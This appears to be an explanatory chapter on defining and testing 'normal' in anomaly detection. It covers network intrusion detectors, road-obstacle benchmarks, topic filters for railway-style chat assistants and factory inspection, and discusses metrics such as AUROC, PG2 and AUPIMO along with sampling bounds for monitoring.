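A warehouse owner decides where the camera hangs and how bright the light is, even if the warehouse handles millions of products. The operators of a computer network, a self-driving car or a chat assistant have much less control over what reaches their detectors. They still have to define what is normal, and they test on unknowns that somebody chose.

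### Network intrusion

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. Some systems compare traffic with known attacks, so they can miss new ones. Others are anomaly detectors, which learn from harmless traffic and flag whatever deviates from it. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) calls the first approach closed-world and the second open-world. Many anomaly detectors use only a summary of each connection, such as its length, number of packets and average packet size, and never read the content of the messages.

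Normal here means harmless traffic. A test covers the attacks that somebody recorded or simulated for a dataset. In use, the unknowns include new attacks, but also new users, software updates and previously unused services.

Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that anomaly detection is poorly suited to finding network intrusions. Harmless traffic varies so much that a detector keeps encountering harmless behaviour it has not seen before. Unusual traffic need not be hostile, so even when the detector correctly flags a connection as unusual, the operator still doesn't know whether it is an attack. Mistakes also matter more than in the not-hotdog app, where they do no damage. A missed intrusion can do damage, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

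Rimmer and colleagues list five assumptions that an anomaly detector needs on a network, and they question all of them:

| Assumption | Problem |
|---|---|
| Harmless traffic forms a region with clear boundaries | Harmless behaviours do not all follow a common distribution |
| The training traffic contains no attacks | Traffic from a live network always needs cleaning |
| Attacks are rare and look unusual | Some attacks are common, and many resemble harmless traffic |
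| Whatever looks unusual is an attack | An alert is most probably false |
| The detector finds all attacks equally well | Attacks differ too much for one method to suit them all |

Scanning is a common attack in which somebody probes a network to find out which machines are reachable and which services they run. Scans now make up a large part of background traffic. Like the 300 scratched bottles on the hypothetical bottling line, they are unacceptable but common enough for a detector to learn them as normal.

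Other attacks consist of connections that look harmless individually. When somebody guesses passwords, each failed login could be a typing error, and only the long series of failures is suspicious. Scoring each connection separately misses the series, so developers add features that describe several connections together, such as the number of recent connections from the same source.

### How harmless traffic changes over time

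*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) measured how well detectors perform when nobody updates them. The study used network traffic that Kyoto University recorded between 2006 and 2015. It trained 11 detection methods on the years up to 2010 and tested them on three periods. The table gives the AUROC for six of them.

| Method | Basis of the anomaly score | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
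|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepSVDD | distance from a compact region of learned features | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| LOF | density compared with that of neighbouring points | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation Forest | how easily random splits separate the input | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| COPOD | how extreme the values are | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |
| BERT | how badly a network predicts hidden values | 84.5% | 86.1% | 28.2% |
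| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing the input | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |

In the last period, ten of the 11 methods scored below 50%, so they tended to rank attacks as more normal than harmless traffic. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic, the requests computers send to look up website addresses, rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Dragoi and colleagues also found that the harmless traffic of 2014–2015 was very different from the harmless traffic of the training years, while the attacks had come to resemble that earlier traffic. The detectors were therefore still applying the old definition of normal fairly consistently, but attacks now fit it better than harmless traffic did.

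A test on the training years alone would not have revealed this. Even the 2011–2013 results would have reassured a deepSVDD user, because the method lost less than six points in that period, before losing more than 50 in the next.

The dataset is unusual, however, because the university collected it with honeypots, machines that pose as ordinary computers to attract attackers. A honeypot starts no connections, so almost everything that reaches it is unsolicited, and 89.5% of the recorded connections count as anomalies. Harmless traffic in an office would look different and could change at a different rate. The data also end in 2015, so they are weak evidence of how fast today's networks change.

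More recent work treats the problem as unsolved. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), even subtle changes in harmless traffic often sharply increase false positives. In *ACORN-IDS*, Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained four detectors once and found that all four got worse as normal traffic changed. They created these changes by sorting the harmless traffic of a single dataset into clusters and using a different cluster at each stage. Because each stage was designed to differ from the earlier ones, the experiment is a weaker guide to real networks than ten years of recorded traffic.

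Their own system, also called ACORN-IDS, keeps learning. At each stage it receives a small set of connections known to be harmless and a larger unlabelled stream. It sorts the stream into clusters, provisionally labels each cluster normal if it contains a known harmless connection and anomalous otherwise, and trains on those labels. Its F1 was on average 62% higher than that of the best earlier system that also kept learning without labelled attacks.

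The method depends heavily on the small trusted set. If a company introduces a new service and nobody adds an example of it to the set, the service's traffic can enter training labeled as anomalous. An attack that falls into the same cluster as a trusted connection enters training labeled as normal. Somebody still has to decide what is harmless at every stage, although they label far fewer connections.

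### Moving a detector to another network

A detector can also fail because its owner installs it somewhere else. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on traffic from one set of industrial devices and tested them, without retraining, on two other networks. Good results on the training network did not carry over to the others. The models were classifiers trained on labelled attacks rather than anomaly detectors.

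Hakim and colleagues then looked for the reason. Every connection has port numbers, which indicate the service it is meant for. Earlier research had shown that a classifier can score well by memorising the ports used in a dataset's attacks, so Hakim and colleagues replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories, but the two best models still relied overwhelmingly on those categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one of the two other networks, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the second. Grouping the ports had not stopped the models from learning a peculiarity of one dataset's attacks.

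Missing features may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. The data from one of the two new networks lacked four of the 16 features, which Hakim and colleagues filled with zeros. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes tests with a similar complication. Models were trained on one of two datasets and tested on the other, in both directions. The random forest, which was the best model on familiar data, performed much worse each time. But the two datasets shared only seven features, so the models had less information in these tests than in the tests on familiar data.

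Anomaly detectors that learn only from harmless traffic also have this problem. Hakim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Verkerken and colleagues, which found that detectors trained without labels performed substantially worse on average when moved to a different dataset. This is expected, since a hospital's harmless traffic is a poor description of a power station's.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

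Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that every detector has some source of anomalies it cannot catch. This matters more on a network than in a factory, because an attacker has a reason to look for such a source and can change an attack until it resembles harmless traffic. A scratch does not change in response to the camera that inspects it, so a production line might never encounter the anomalies its detector would miss.

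An attacker may also influence the definition of normal. Regular retraining helps a detector keep up with harmless changes, but the new training data can include traffic from the attacker. Rimmer and colleagues point out that most research on such attacks assumes too much, for example that the attacker can see the training data and the features the detector uses. They consider the practical effect of these attacks unknown.

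### Road scenes and two definitions of an anomaly

Self-driving cars use networks that assign every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or person. These networks are closed-world classifiers, so they also assign one of these classes to a sleigh or a tree stump. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for detecting such objects. It has two parts, each with its own definition of an anomaly.

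In the first part of the benchmark, an anomaly is any object, anywhere in the picture, that fits none of the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street images. A car in an unfamiliar colour counts as normal because it is still a car. In the second part, an anomaly is any object on the road, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Here the benchmark ignores everything beside the road.

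| Object | Fits no known class | Obstructs the road |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffed toy on the road | anomaly | anomaly |
| Bicycle lying on the road | normal | **anomaly** |
| Cow in a field beside the road | **anomaly** | ignored |
| Patch of road with an unusual surface | normal | normal |

The bicycle is an anomaly only under the second definition, because Cityscapes has a class for bicycles. Chan and colleagues introduced this definition partly because the first can be unclear. For instance, a vehicle may be somewhere between a car and a van, and a driver doesn't need to decide which it is before braking.

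The second definition covers more than its test does. All the obstacles in the test images also fit the first definition, so the images contain stuffed toys and tree stumps but no bicycles. The older LostAndFound dataset included bicycles and children as obstacles, but Chan and colleagues left those images out of their comparison because the methods they were testing look for unfamiliar objects. A good score therefore doesn't show that a detector would flag the bicycle. This need not be dangerous if the car's ordinary network recognises the bicycle, but safety then depends on both systems, and the test covers only one.

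The next table, calculated from Chan and colleagues' published counts, shows how five methods did on the 327 obstacle images, which contain 388 obstacles. An obstacle counts as missed if the overlap between it and the flagged area is 25% or less. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if no more than 25% of it covers an obstacle.

| Method | How it finds obstacles | Obstacles missed | False alarms per image |
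|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | low density of the network's features | 37% | 33.6 |
| Maximum softmax | low confidence of the classifier | 66% | 4.6 |
| Road inpainting | difference from a reconstructed road | 20% | 1.8 |
| SynBoost | difference from a reconstructed image, with other signals | 34% | 1.1 |
| Maximized entropy | training to be uncertain about other objects | 35% | 0.5 |

Embedding density raised more than 70 times as many false alarms as maximized entropy, though the two missed about the same share of obstacles. Chan and colleagues attribute the weakness of methods based on Cityscapes statistics to the change in the images, and specifically mention the variety of road surfaces. An unusual surface is safe to drive on, so flagging it is the same error as rejecting a good bottle because it lies on an unfamiliar background.

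Maximized entropy and SynBoost both used extra training images as stand-ins for anomalies. This helped much more here than random photographs did in factory inspection, probably because an unfamiliar object differs from the road in the same way any object does. But the void classifier also used extra data and still missed 90% of the obstacles.

These results date from 2021, so they are better evidence of the kinds of errors detectors make than of how well the best current detectors perform. Chan and colleagues also set each method's threshold to maximize its pixel-level F1 on the test images, which would be impossible for a car on an unfamiliar road.

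### Weather, places and new vehicles

The obstacle images come from Germany and Switzerland and include some snow and night scenes. Chan and colleagues left another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, out of their experiments because these differed so much from the training data. Excluding them makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but the published scores do not cover conditions in which a driver most needs help to see an obstacle.

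A manufacturer could forbid the system to drive in snowstorms. Factories use similar restrictions, but this one is harder to enforce because the car must detect that a snowstorm has started.

The objects found on the road also change. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes how driving datasets lose relevance as new types of vehicles and small electric vehicles appear, and also mentions cars whose cameras differ from those that recorded the data. An electric scooter on the pavement may be an anomaly to a detector with an old list of classes, even in a city where scooters are common. A scooter lying across the lane is an obstacle under the second definition whether the list is old or new.

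No test can include everything that might fall onto a road. The first part of the benchmark has 26 types of anomalies in 100 images, and the second has 31 types of obstacles. Chan and colleagues write that these are nowhere near enough to represent every possible anomaly, and warn against treating a score as a guarantee of safety.

### Assistants that should stay on topic

A company that builds an assistant on a language model usually wants it to do one job. A railway company, for example, might write in the assistant's standing instructions that it helps passengers with timetables, tickets and refunds. The model could also solve equations or write poems, so the company may add a filter that rejects off-topic requests before the model answers them. Normal then means "within the product's stated purpose", and an off-topic request is an anomaly even if it is harmless and common.

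A simple filter uses a language network to turn the stated purpose and the user's request into lists of numbers, much as CLIP does with images and texts. The less similar the two lists are, the higher the anomaly score. Another filter is a classifier that takes both texts as input and estimates whether the request fits the purpose. It needs examples of on-topic and off-topic requests for training.

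Both kinds can confuse the subject of a request with its purpose. The scores in this example are invented:

| Request to the railway assistant | Correct answer | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| When is the last train to Leeds? | normal | 0.1 |
| Write a poem about a late train | anomaly | 0.3 |
| It still won't let me pay | normal | 0.6 |
| Solve this equation | anomaly | 0.9 |

The poem scores low because it mentions a train, while the passenger who can't pay scores higher because the message contains no railway words. An anomaly outranks a normal request in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 75%. The same filter would have had an AUROC of 100% if the developer had tested it only on off-topic requests like the equation, and 50% if every off-topic request had been like the poem.

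Much of the result therefore depends on how a developer makes the off-topic examples. The easiest way is to borrow requests that people sent to other products. Most of these will be about something else entirely, like the far datasets in out-of-distribution research, so a filter can reject them even if it captures the product's purpose only roughly. Some will also be wrongly labeled as off-topic. "How do I get my money back?" may come from a clothing shop's records, but a railway's customers could reasonably ask it too.

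A developer can instead ask a language model to write requests that fall just outside the product's purpose. This makes a harder and more useful test, and it works before the product has any users. But the developer's instructions and the model's tendencies limit what the examples cover. If the requests are all complete, polite sentences in English, the test leaves out misspellings, other languages and fragments such as "and on Sunday?".

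That fragment is on topic if the user has just asked for a timetable, but off topic if they have just asked about a museum's opening hours. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Valko solved a similar problem by comparing a drug dose with the patient's age, which made context part of the definition of normal. A filter can do the same by including the earlier messages.

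The stated purpose also doesn't settle every case. "Can I bring my dog?" isn't about timetables, tickets or refunds, yet most passengers would expect a railway's assistant to answer it. The company has to decide whether this question is normal before anyone can say whether the filter made a mistake. A passenger whose question is wrongly rejected may give up, so false positives can be harder to notice here than on a production line, where a worker can inspect the rejected bottle.

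### Who controls the inputs, and does normal stay the same?

| Setting | Who controls the inputs | What happens to the definition of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed production line | mostly the factory | changes when the factory changes its rules or its product |
| Computer network | users and attackers | stays the same in words, but harmless traffic keeps changing |
| Road, known classes | nobody | grows out of date as new kinds of objects appear |
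| Road, obstacles | nobody | stays the same, but roads and weather vary |
| Topic filter | users, some of whom try to get past it | changes whenever the company changes the product's purpose |

Networks are the hardest case on both points, because an attacker can search for inputs that the detector accepts, and harmless traffic changes even without an attack. Almost anything can appear on a road, but an obstacle such as a tree stump isn't designed to evade detection. Users of an assistant can rephrase a rejected request until it passes, although most just want an answer.

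A company that adds hotel bookings to its railway assistant knows when the definition changed, so it can rewrite the stated purpose, retest the filter and retrain it if necessary. A network operator gets no such notice when a software update changes the traffic of a thousand computers. The written definition, "harmless traffic", is still correct, so the operator can't use it to discover that the detector's learned version is out of date.

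## How can a developer measure and narrow the gap?

A definition as short as "harmless traffic" gives a developer little to test. A more useful definition is detailed enough that two people who sort the same inputs would usually agree, and it also covers inputs that the detector is not meant to judge. Here is a possible definition for the not-hotdog detector:

| Group | Definition | What the app does |
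|---|---|---|
| Normal | realistic photo that shows a sausage in a sliced bun | answers "hotdog" |
| Permitted variation | any topping, type of sausage, background or angle; other food in the picture; evening light | still answers "hotdog" |
| Anomaly | realistic photo of anything else, such as an empty bun, a corn dog or a cat | answers "not hotdog" |
| Out of scope | drawings, and photos too dark or blurred for a person to judge | asks for another photo |

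Permitted variation is part of normal, but it has its own row because a developer can easily forget to test it. The last row covers the sketch of a hotdog, which had no correct label while the developer assumed that nobody would upload one. Some photos will still be unclear, such as one of a half-eaten hotdog, so the developer should name someone to decide these cases and record the decisions.

Engineers already write similar documents for factory cameras. The German engineering association VDI has a series of guidelines on machine vision, with separate parts for requirement specifications and acceptance tests. Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* explains that the specifications part helps suppliers and users, early in a project, to identify and write down the factors that influence an inspection.

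### Separate test sets

Each row of the definition needs its own test images. Photos of hotdogs measure the false positive rate, and photos of other things measure recall. Drawings and dark photos measure how often the app correctly asks for another picture. The developer should also count how many valid photos the app rejects.

Combining these sets can hide a problem. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 9 of 900 ordinary hotdog photos and 30 of 100 taken in evening light. The overall false positive rate is only 3.9%, but the app fails on 30% of the evening photos. If the definition of normal later changes, the developer has to relabel the images and can use S-AUROC to check whether retraining had any effect.

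In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested permitted variation on MVTec LOCO, the dataset with missing and wrongly combined parts. They randomly darkened some test images, zoomed out on others and left the rest alone. These changes don't affect whether a product has the right parts, but SALAD's AUROC on logical anomalies fell from 96.4% to 62.3%. The AUROC of CSAD, another method that checks the composition of an image, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. Many altered images of good products received higher anomaly scores than the median unaltered anomaly.

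### Benchmarking by scenario

A developer choosing a detector will probably look at published benchmarks first. Many of these average results over unrelated datasets, and on one such benchmark, ADBench, the crude rule of Röchner and colleagues did about as well as recent methods. Their 2025 paper reporting this result proposes comparing detectors by scenario instead, where a scenario is a group of applications with the same technical requirements, even if they come from different fields.

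Experts find the right scenario by translating a practical need into such requirements. Monitoring patients in intensive care, for example, requires immediate results and high recall. Financial fraud and network intrusion belong in one scenario because people hide both on purpose and each investigation is expensive, so precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) matters most. Checking medical databases and searching astronomical data can share another because neither is urgent, and finding many kinds of anomaly is more useful than finding the same kind repeatedly.

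A method with a low average score can still be the best at detecting one type of anomaly. On ADBench, LOF ranks low overall but beats the other methods on local anomalies, which are unusual only in comparison with nearby points. A developer who expects local anomalies and looks only at the overall ranking would reject the best method for them.

The number of scenarios could easily become unmanageable. Röchner and colleagues provisionally list eight properties, with two to five values each, which makes 9,720 possible combinations. To limit the number, they would create a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike. The list includes "robustness" as a possible requirement but doesn't specify which changes a detector should tolerate, so a developer would still need a written definition of normal.

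Röchner and colleagues acknowledge that broad benchmarks also have advantages. These benchmarks give researchers a common point of comparison and show whether a method works outside the field it was designed for. With hundreds of narrow benchmarks, results could become impossible to compare, and researchers could more easily find an objective on which a new method wins. Röchner and colleagues reply that the scenario, not the algorithm, should determine the objective, and that comparisons across unrelated datasets are "broad but shallow".

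Their evidence against overall averages is stronger than their evidence for scenarios. They have not tested whether a ranking within one scenario predicts detector performance on a new application in that scenario. Until someone does, a reasonable compromise is to keep the broad collections and publish results separately for each type of anomaly, which is how researchers found the strength of LOF.

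### Recommendations from factory inspection

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) makes more specific recommendations for industrial inspection. The researchers, from the car-parts manufacturer Valeo and the chip company Intel, compared eight detectors trained on normal images, using several datasets with defects from real production.

They recommend testing on several difficult datasets, because success on MVTec AD no longer predicts success elsewhere. GLASS, for instance, had the highest AUROC of the eight on images of pills (95.5%) but the lowest on 12 products from the VIADUCT dataset (76.9%). The older PatchCore did best on VIADUCT, with 86.5%.

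Baitieva and colleagues also want researchers to stop using the test set to decide when to end training. To see how much the stopping point matters, they set aside a tenth of the training data from VAD, a dataset of real production defects, and used the results on that part to decide when to stop. SimpleNet's AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%, with 12 passes through the data instead of 160. Using the test set to choose the stopping point could similarly inflate a score. They therefore recommend a fixed training length, and datasets with a separate validation set that includes defects.

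Another recommendation is to process images in the same way for every method. Some researchers crop the edges of test images, which removes false alarms in the background but would also hide any defect near the edge. The effect of image size also differs between methods. Doubling the width and height from 256 to 512 pixels raised PatchCore's AUROC from 91.4% to 94.4% on eight products, many of them with small defects. The same change lowered Reverse Distillation's AUROC from 84.7% to 69.8% on VAD, where some defects are large.

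In one experiment, replacing 16% of the normal training images with defective ones lowered PatchCore's average AUROC from 89.2% to 84.7%. In another, adding labelled real defects to the training data helped surprisingly little. A method trained with 1,000 of them on VAD reached 89.0%, only one point more than PatchCore reached without any.

Baitieva and colleagues also tested changes in imaging conditions. They altered each test image with one or two random effects, such as blur, noise, shadows or a slight rotation. PatchCore's average AUROC over three datasets fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and Reverse Distillation's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%. Real changes in light, background and angle lowered the scores much less. On photographs of engine blades, PatchCore lost 1.6 points and Reverse Distillation lost 3.7.

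The artificial effects may have been harsher than the real ones. Some could also have made the labels wrong, because a random crop can cut a defect out of the picture and a black shadow can cover it. A developer who creates permitted variation with software should check that every defect is still visible afterwards.

### Why isn't AUROC enough when defects are rare?

Suppose one item in 1,000 is defective, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 items, it finds 95 of the 100 defective ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are genuine. In general, if a share π of the items is defective, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of genuine alarms is

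πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With the same recall and false positive rate, more than 99% of the alarms would be genuine on MVTec AD's test set, where nearly three quarters of the items are defective. On the production line, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

A detector can still be useful when only 9% of its alarms are genuine. A worker who checks every alarm inspects only about 1.1% of the items and finds 95% of the defects. But the same detector would be unacceptable if every alarm stopped the production line.

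AUROC doesn't show which of these situations a factory will face. Suppose one detector scores every defect above 99% of the good items but below the remaining 1%. Another scores 99% of the defects above every good item and the remaining 1% below every good item. Both have an AUROC of 99%. To find any defects, the first has to flag at least 1% of the good items, so only about 9% of its alarms are genuine. The second can find 99% of the defects with no false alarms.

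Baitieva and colleagues therefore use an additional measure, PG2. They set the threshold so that the detector misses 2% of the defective parts, then calculate the share of good parts it passes. The table shows the results of five methods on VAD.

| Method | AUROC | PG2 |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% |
| Reverse Distillation | 84.7% | 20.1% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |
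| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% |

PatchCore has the highest AUROC, but a factory that allowed it to miss only 2% of defects would have to recheck 83.5% of its good parts. MSFlow would pass considerably more good parts despite its lower AUROC. None of the five would save inspectors much work at this recall.

### Measuring recall with almost no false alarms

Standard scores for locating damage are also poor measures of performance when false alarms must be rare. AU-PRO usually allows a detector to mark up to 30% of the undamaged pixels as damaged. *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stricter measure.

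They begin with the normal test images and calculate the average share of pixels that a detector wrongly marks at each threshold. They keep only the thresholds at which this share is between 0.00001 and 0.0001. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that means between 10 and 100 wrongly marked pixels on average. They then take each defective image and measure how much of the damage the detector marks at these thresholds. If T(f) is the marked share of the damage when the false positive rate is f, the image's score is

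AUPIMO = (1 / ln 10) · ∫ T(f)/f df, from f = 0.00001 to f = 0.0001.

Dividing by f gives equal weight to equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a detector marks 20% of a scratch at false positive rates up to about 0.00003 and 60% at higher ones. Since 0.00003 is about halfway along the logarithmic scale, the image scores about 40%.

The next table shows average results for locating damage on MVTec AD. The AUROC here is for individual pixels.

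| Method | AUROC | AU-PRO | AUPIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM (small network) | 96.6% | 91.6% | 25.8% |
| FastFlow (WideResNet-50) | 97.0% | 90.9% | 28.5% |
| SimpleNet | 97.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% |
| PatchCore (large network) | 98.4% | 93.5% | 73.2% |
| U-Flow | 98.7% | 94.9% | 66.1% |

FastFlow and SimpleNet have almost the same AUROC, but SimpleNet finds two and a half times as much of the damage when false alarms have to be rare. U-Flow ranks first on the two older measures but third on AUPIMO. On VisA, the large PatchCore scored 98.7% on AUROC but only 48.7% on AUPIMO. Bertoldo and colleagues conclude that neither dataset is close to solved.

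AUPIMO gives every defective image its own score, so a developer can see which defects a detector missed. Because its thresholds depend only on normal images, a factory could choose a threshold the same way before seeing any defects. But the normal images would have to include all the permitted variation.

AUPIMO's false positive rates are shares of pixels, not of items, so they cannot replace the 1% in the calculation for rare defects. In images of a million pixels, an average rate of 0.0001 could mean 100 wrongly marked pixels in every good image, or 10,000 in one good image out of 100 and none in the rest. A factory that rejects any item with a marked pixel would reject all its good items in the first case and 1% of them in the second.

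Bertoldo and colleagues suggest that users could ignore marked regions smaller than AUPIMO's lower limit, which would be 10 pixels in such an image. This is safe on MVTec AD, where no defect is that small, but not in a factory that has to find defects a few pixels wide.

### Controlling the inputs

Once a developer knows which inputs cause errors, they can try to keep those inputs from reaching the detector, as a factory does by fixing the camera in place and enclosing the line. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) recommends suitable sensors and lighting to improve image quality, and notes that moving to a more advanced inspection system requires an upfront investment. The factory also has to maintain the equipment and may have to adjust it for each new product. Steady lighting makes good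 bottles look more alike, but it gives the detector no information about unfamiliar kinds of defects.

An automatic check can catch the images that are still unsuitable. It might measure the brightness of an empty part of the conveyor belt or the sharpness of a printed mark, or confirm that the picture contains exactly one item. Baitieva and colleagues observe that most anomaly detectors could also detect changed conditions. But a high anomaly score doesn't show whether the lamp or the bottle has changed. The check should therefore measure something that a defect is unlikely to affect, such as the brightness of the empty belt.

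If the check rejects 0.5% of the valid images on a line that makes 10,000 items a day, workers have to rephotograph or inspect about 50 extra items. Passing rejected items without inspection would be worse. Suppose the check rejects the images of 10 out of 100 defective bottles, perhaps because the bottles are in pieces. If the detector finds 86 of the other 90, its recall appears to be 96%. But if the line passes the ten rejected bottles, overall recall is only 86%.

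A phone app can only ask for a brighter photo. Each request costs the user time, and some users will give up.

### Widening the training data

The other remedy is to train the detector on more of the permitted variation. This is often the only choice when users control the camera, and it may be cheaper than new equipment if good items are easy to photograph. However, the detector may then classify some defects as normal.

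Suppose a clean patch of a bottle has a brightness of 80 in regular light and 50 in dim light, and a stained patch has a brightness of 52 in regular light. A nearest-neighbour detector trained only on images taken in regular light gives the stain a distance of 28 from normal. After the developer adds images taken in dim light, the distance falls to 2, and the detector accepts the stain as normal. If the system records the lighting for each image, the developer can avoid this by comparing each bottle only with examples taken in the same light.

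Combinations can cause the same problem. The juice bottles in MVTec LOCO contain cherry, orange or banana juice, each with a picture of the matching fruit on the label. Efe and Temizel note that a classifier with a single normal class may learn to accept any of the juices and any of the pictures, and then miss a bottle of banana juice with a cherry on the label. Their method therefore sorts the normal images into clusters and treats each cluster as a separate normal class.

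A developer can also try to remove the effects of lighting from the features. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, changed the light and background in normal images and recorded how a network's 768-dimensional features changed. They selected 32 directions that captured the main changes. They then measured how the features of each damaged patch in AeBAD-S, the dataset of engine blades, differed from the detector's expected values. On average, 42% of this difference (measured by squared length) lay along the 32 directions, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen directions. Removing the effects of light and background therefore also removes much of the evidence of damage.

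Their detector still recognised damaged blades well, with an image AUROC of 91.0% across the changes in conditions. The differences at normal patches shrank by almost the same proportion, so damaged patches still stood out. But full removal could erase the evidence of where the damage was. To locate the damage, they removed only the directions that tended to vary across the whole image and kept the most localised ones.

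Another approach, by Efe and Temizel, starts from a written definition of normal. For a box of pushpins, the definition is that each of its 15 compartments holds exactly one pin. A language model uses the definition to generate 20 ways of violating it, such as two pins in one compartment, and an image editor applies them to photographs of good products. After people check the results, a classifier learns to tell the good products from the edited ones. It classifies a new image without measuring its distance from stored normal images.

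| Method | AUROC, original images | AUROC, some images darkened or zoomed out |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| Classifier, all training variations | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Classifier, no training on changes in brightness or zooming out | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The last row is the fairest test of robustness, because the classifier was not trained on the changes used in the test. Efe and Temizel included it because an earlier benchmark, RobustAD, came with a warning that training on a test's own alterations can leak the test into the training data. All their changes were artificial, so they make no claim about real changes in light or camera position. The classifier is slightly worse than CSAD and SALAD on the original images, and its training covers only the violations that the language model proposed and the editor could draw.

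If a factory can cheaply control the camera and lighting, doing so is usually safer than training the detector on more variation, because it reduces false alarms without making the detector accept more. Wider training is better kept for variation that nobody can prevent. After each addition to the training data, the developer should measure recall again as well as false alarms, because a detector that accepted everything would raise no false alarms but miss every anomaly.

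### What can monitoring establish?

A developer can find out whether the written definition matches real use by drawing a random sample of inputs and asking a person to sort them. Suppose 3,000 independent samples contain no out-of-scope inputs. The true share could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If p is the true share, the probability of finding none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

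p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is about 0.1% for 3,000 samples. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true share were higher than 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain at least one out-of-scope input more than 95% of the time.

Even with a bound of 0.1%, an app that receives 100,000 photos a day could get up to 100 out-of-scope inputs daily. If the person finds one such input among the 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%.

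The samples must be independent. Three thousand consecutive images from one afternoon may all show the same batch in the same light, so they contain much less information than images drawn at random over several months. The bound also holds only while the source of inputs stays the same. If the factory changes its supplier, or an update lets users upload pictures from the web, the old samples no longer represent the detector's inputs, and the developer has to start a new count.

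The same calculation shows how hard it is to check recall for rare defects. If an inspector examines 3,000 items that the detector passed and finds no defects, the upper bound on the share of passed items that are defective is again 0.1%. But if one item in 1,000 was defective to begin with, a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet that bound. With a recall of 95%, about one passed item in 20,000 would be defective, and the inspector would have to examine about 60,000 passed items without finding a defect to establish a bound that low.

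Estimating recall by testing known defective items takes much less work, but it covers only the kinds of defects the factory has already collected. Inspecting a random sample of passed items can reveal other kinds, so it is worth doing even when the sample is too small to give a useful bound.
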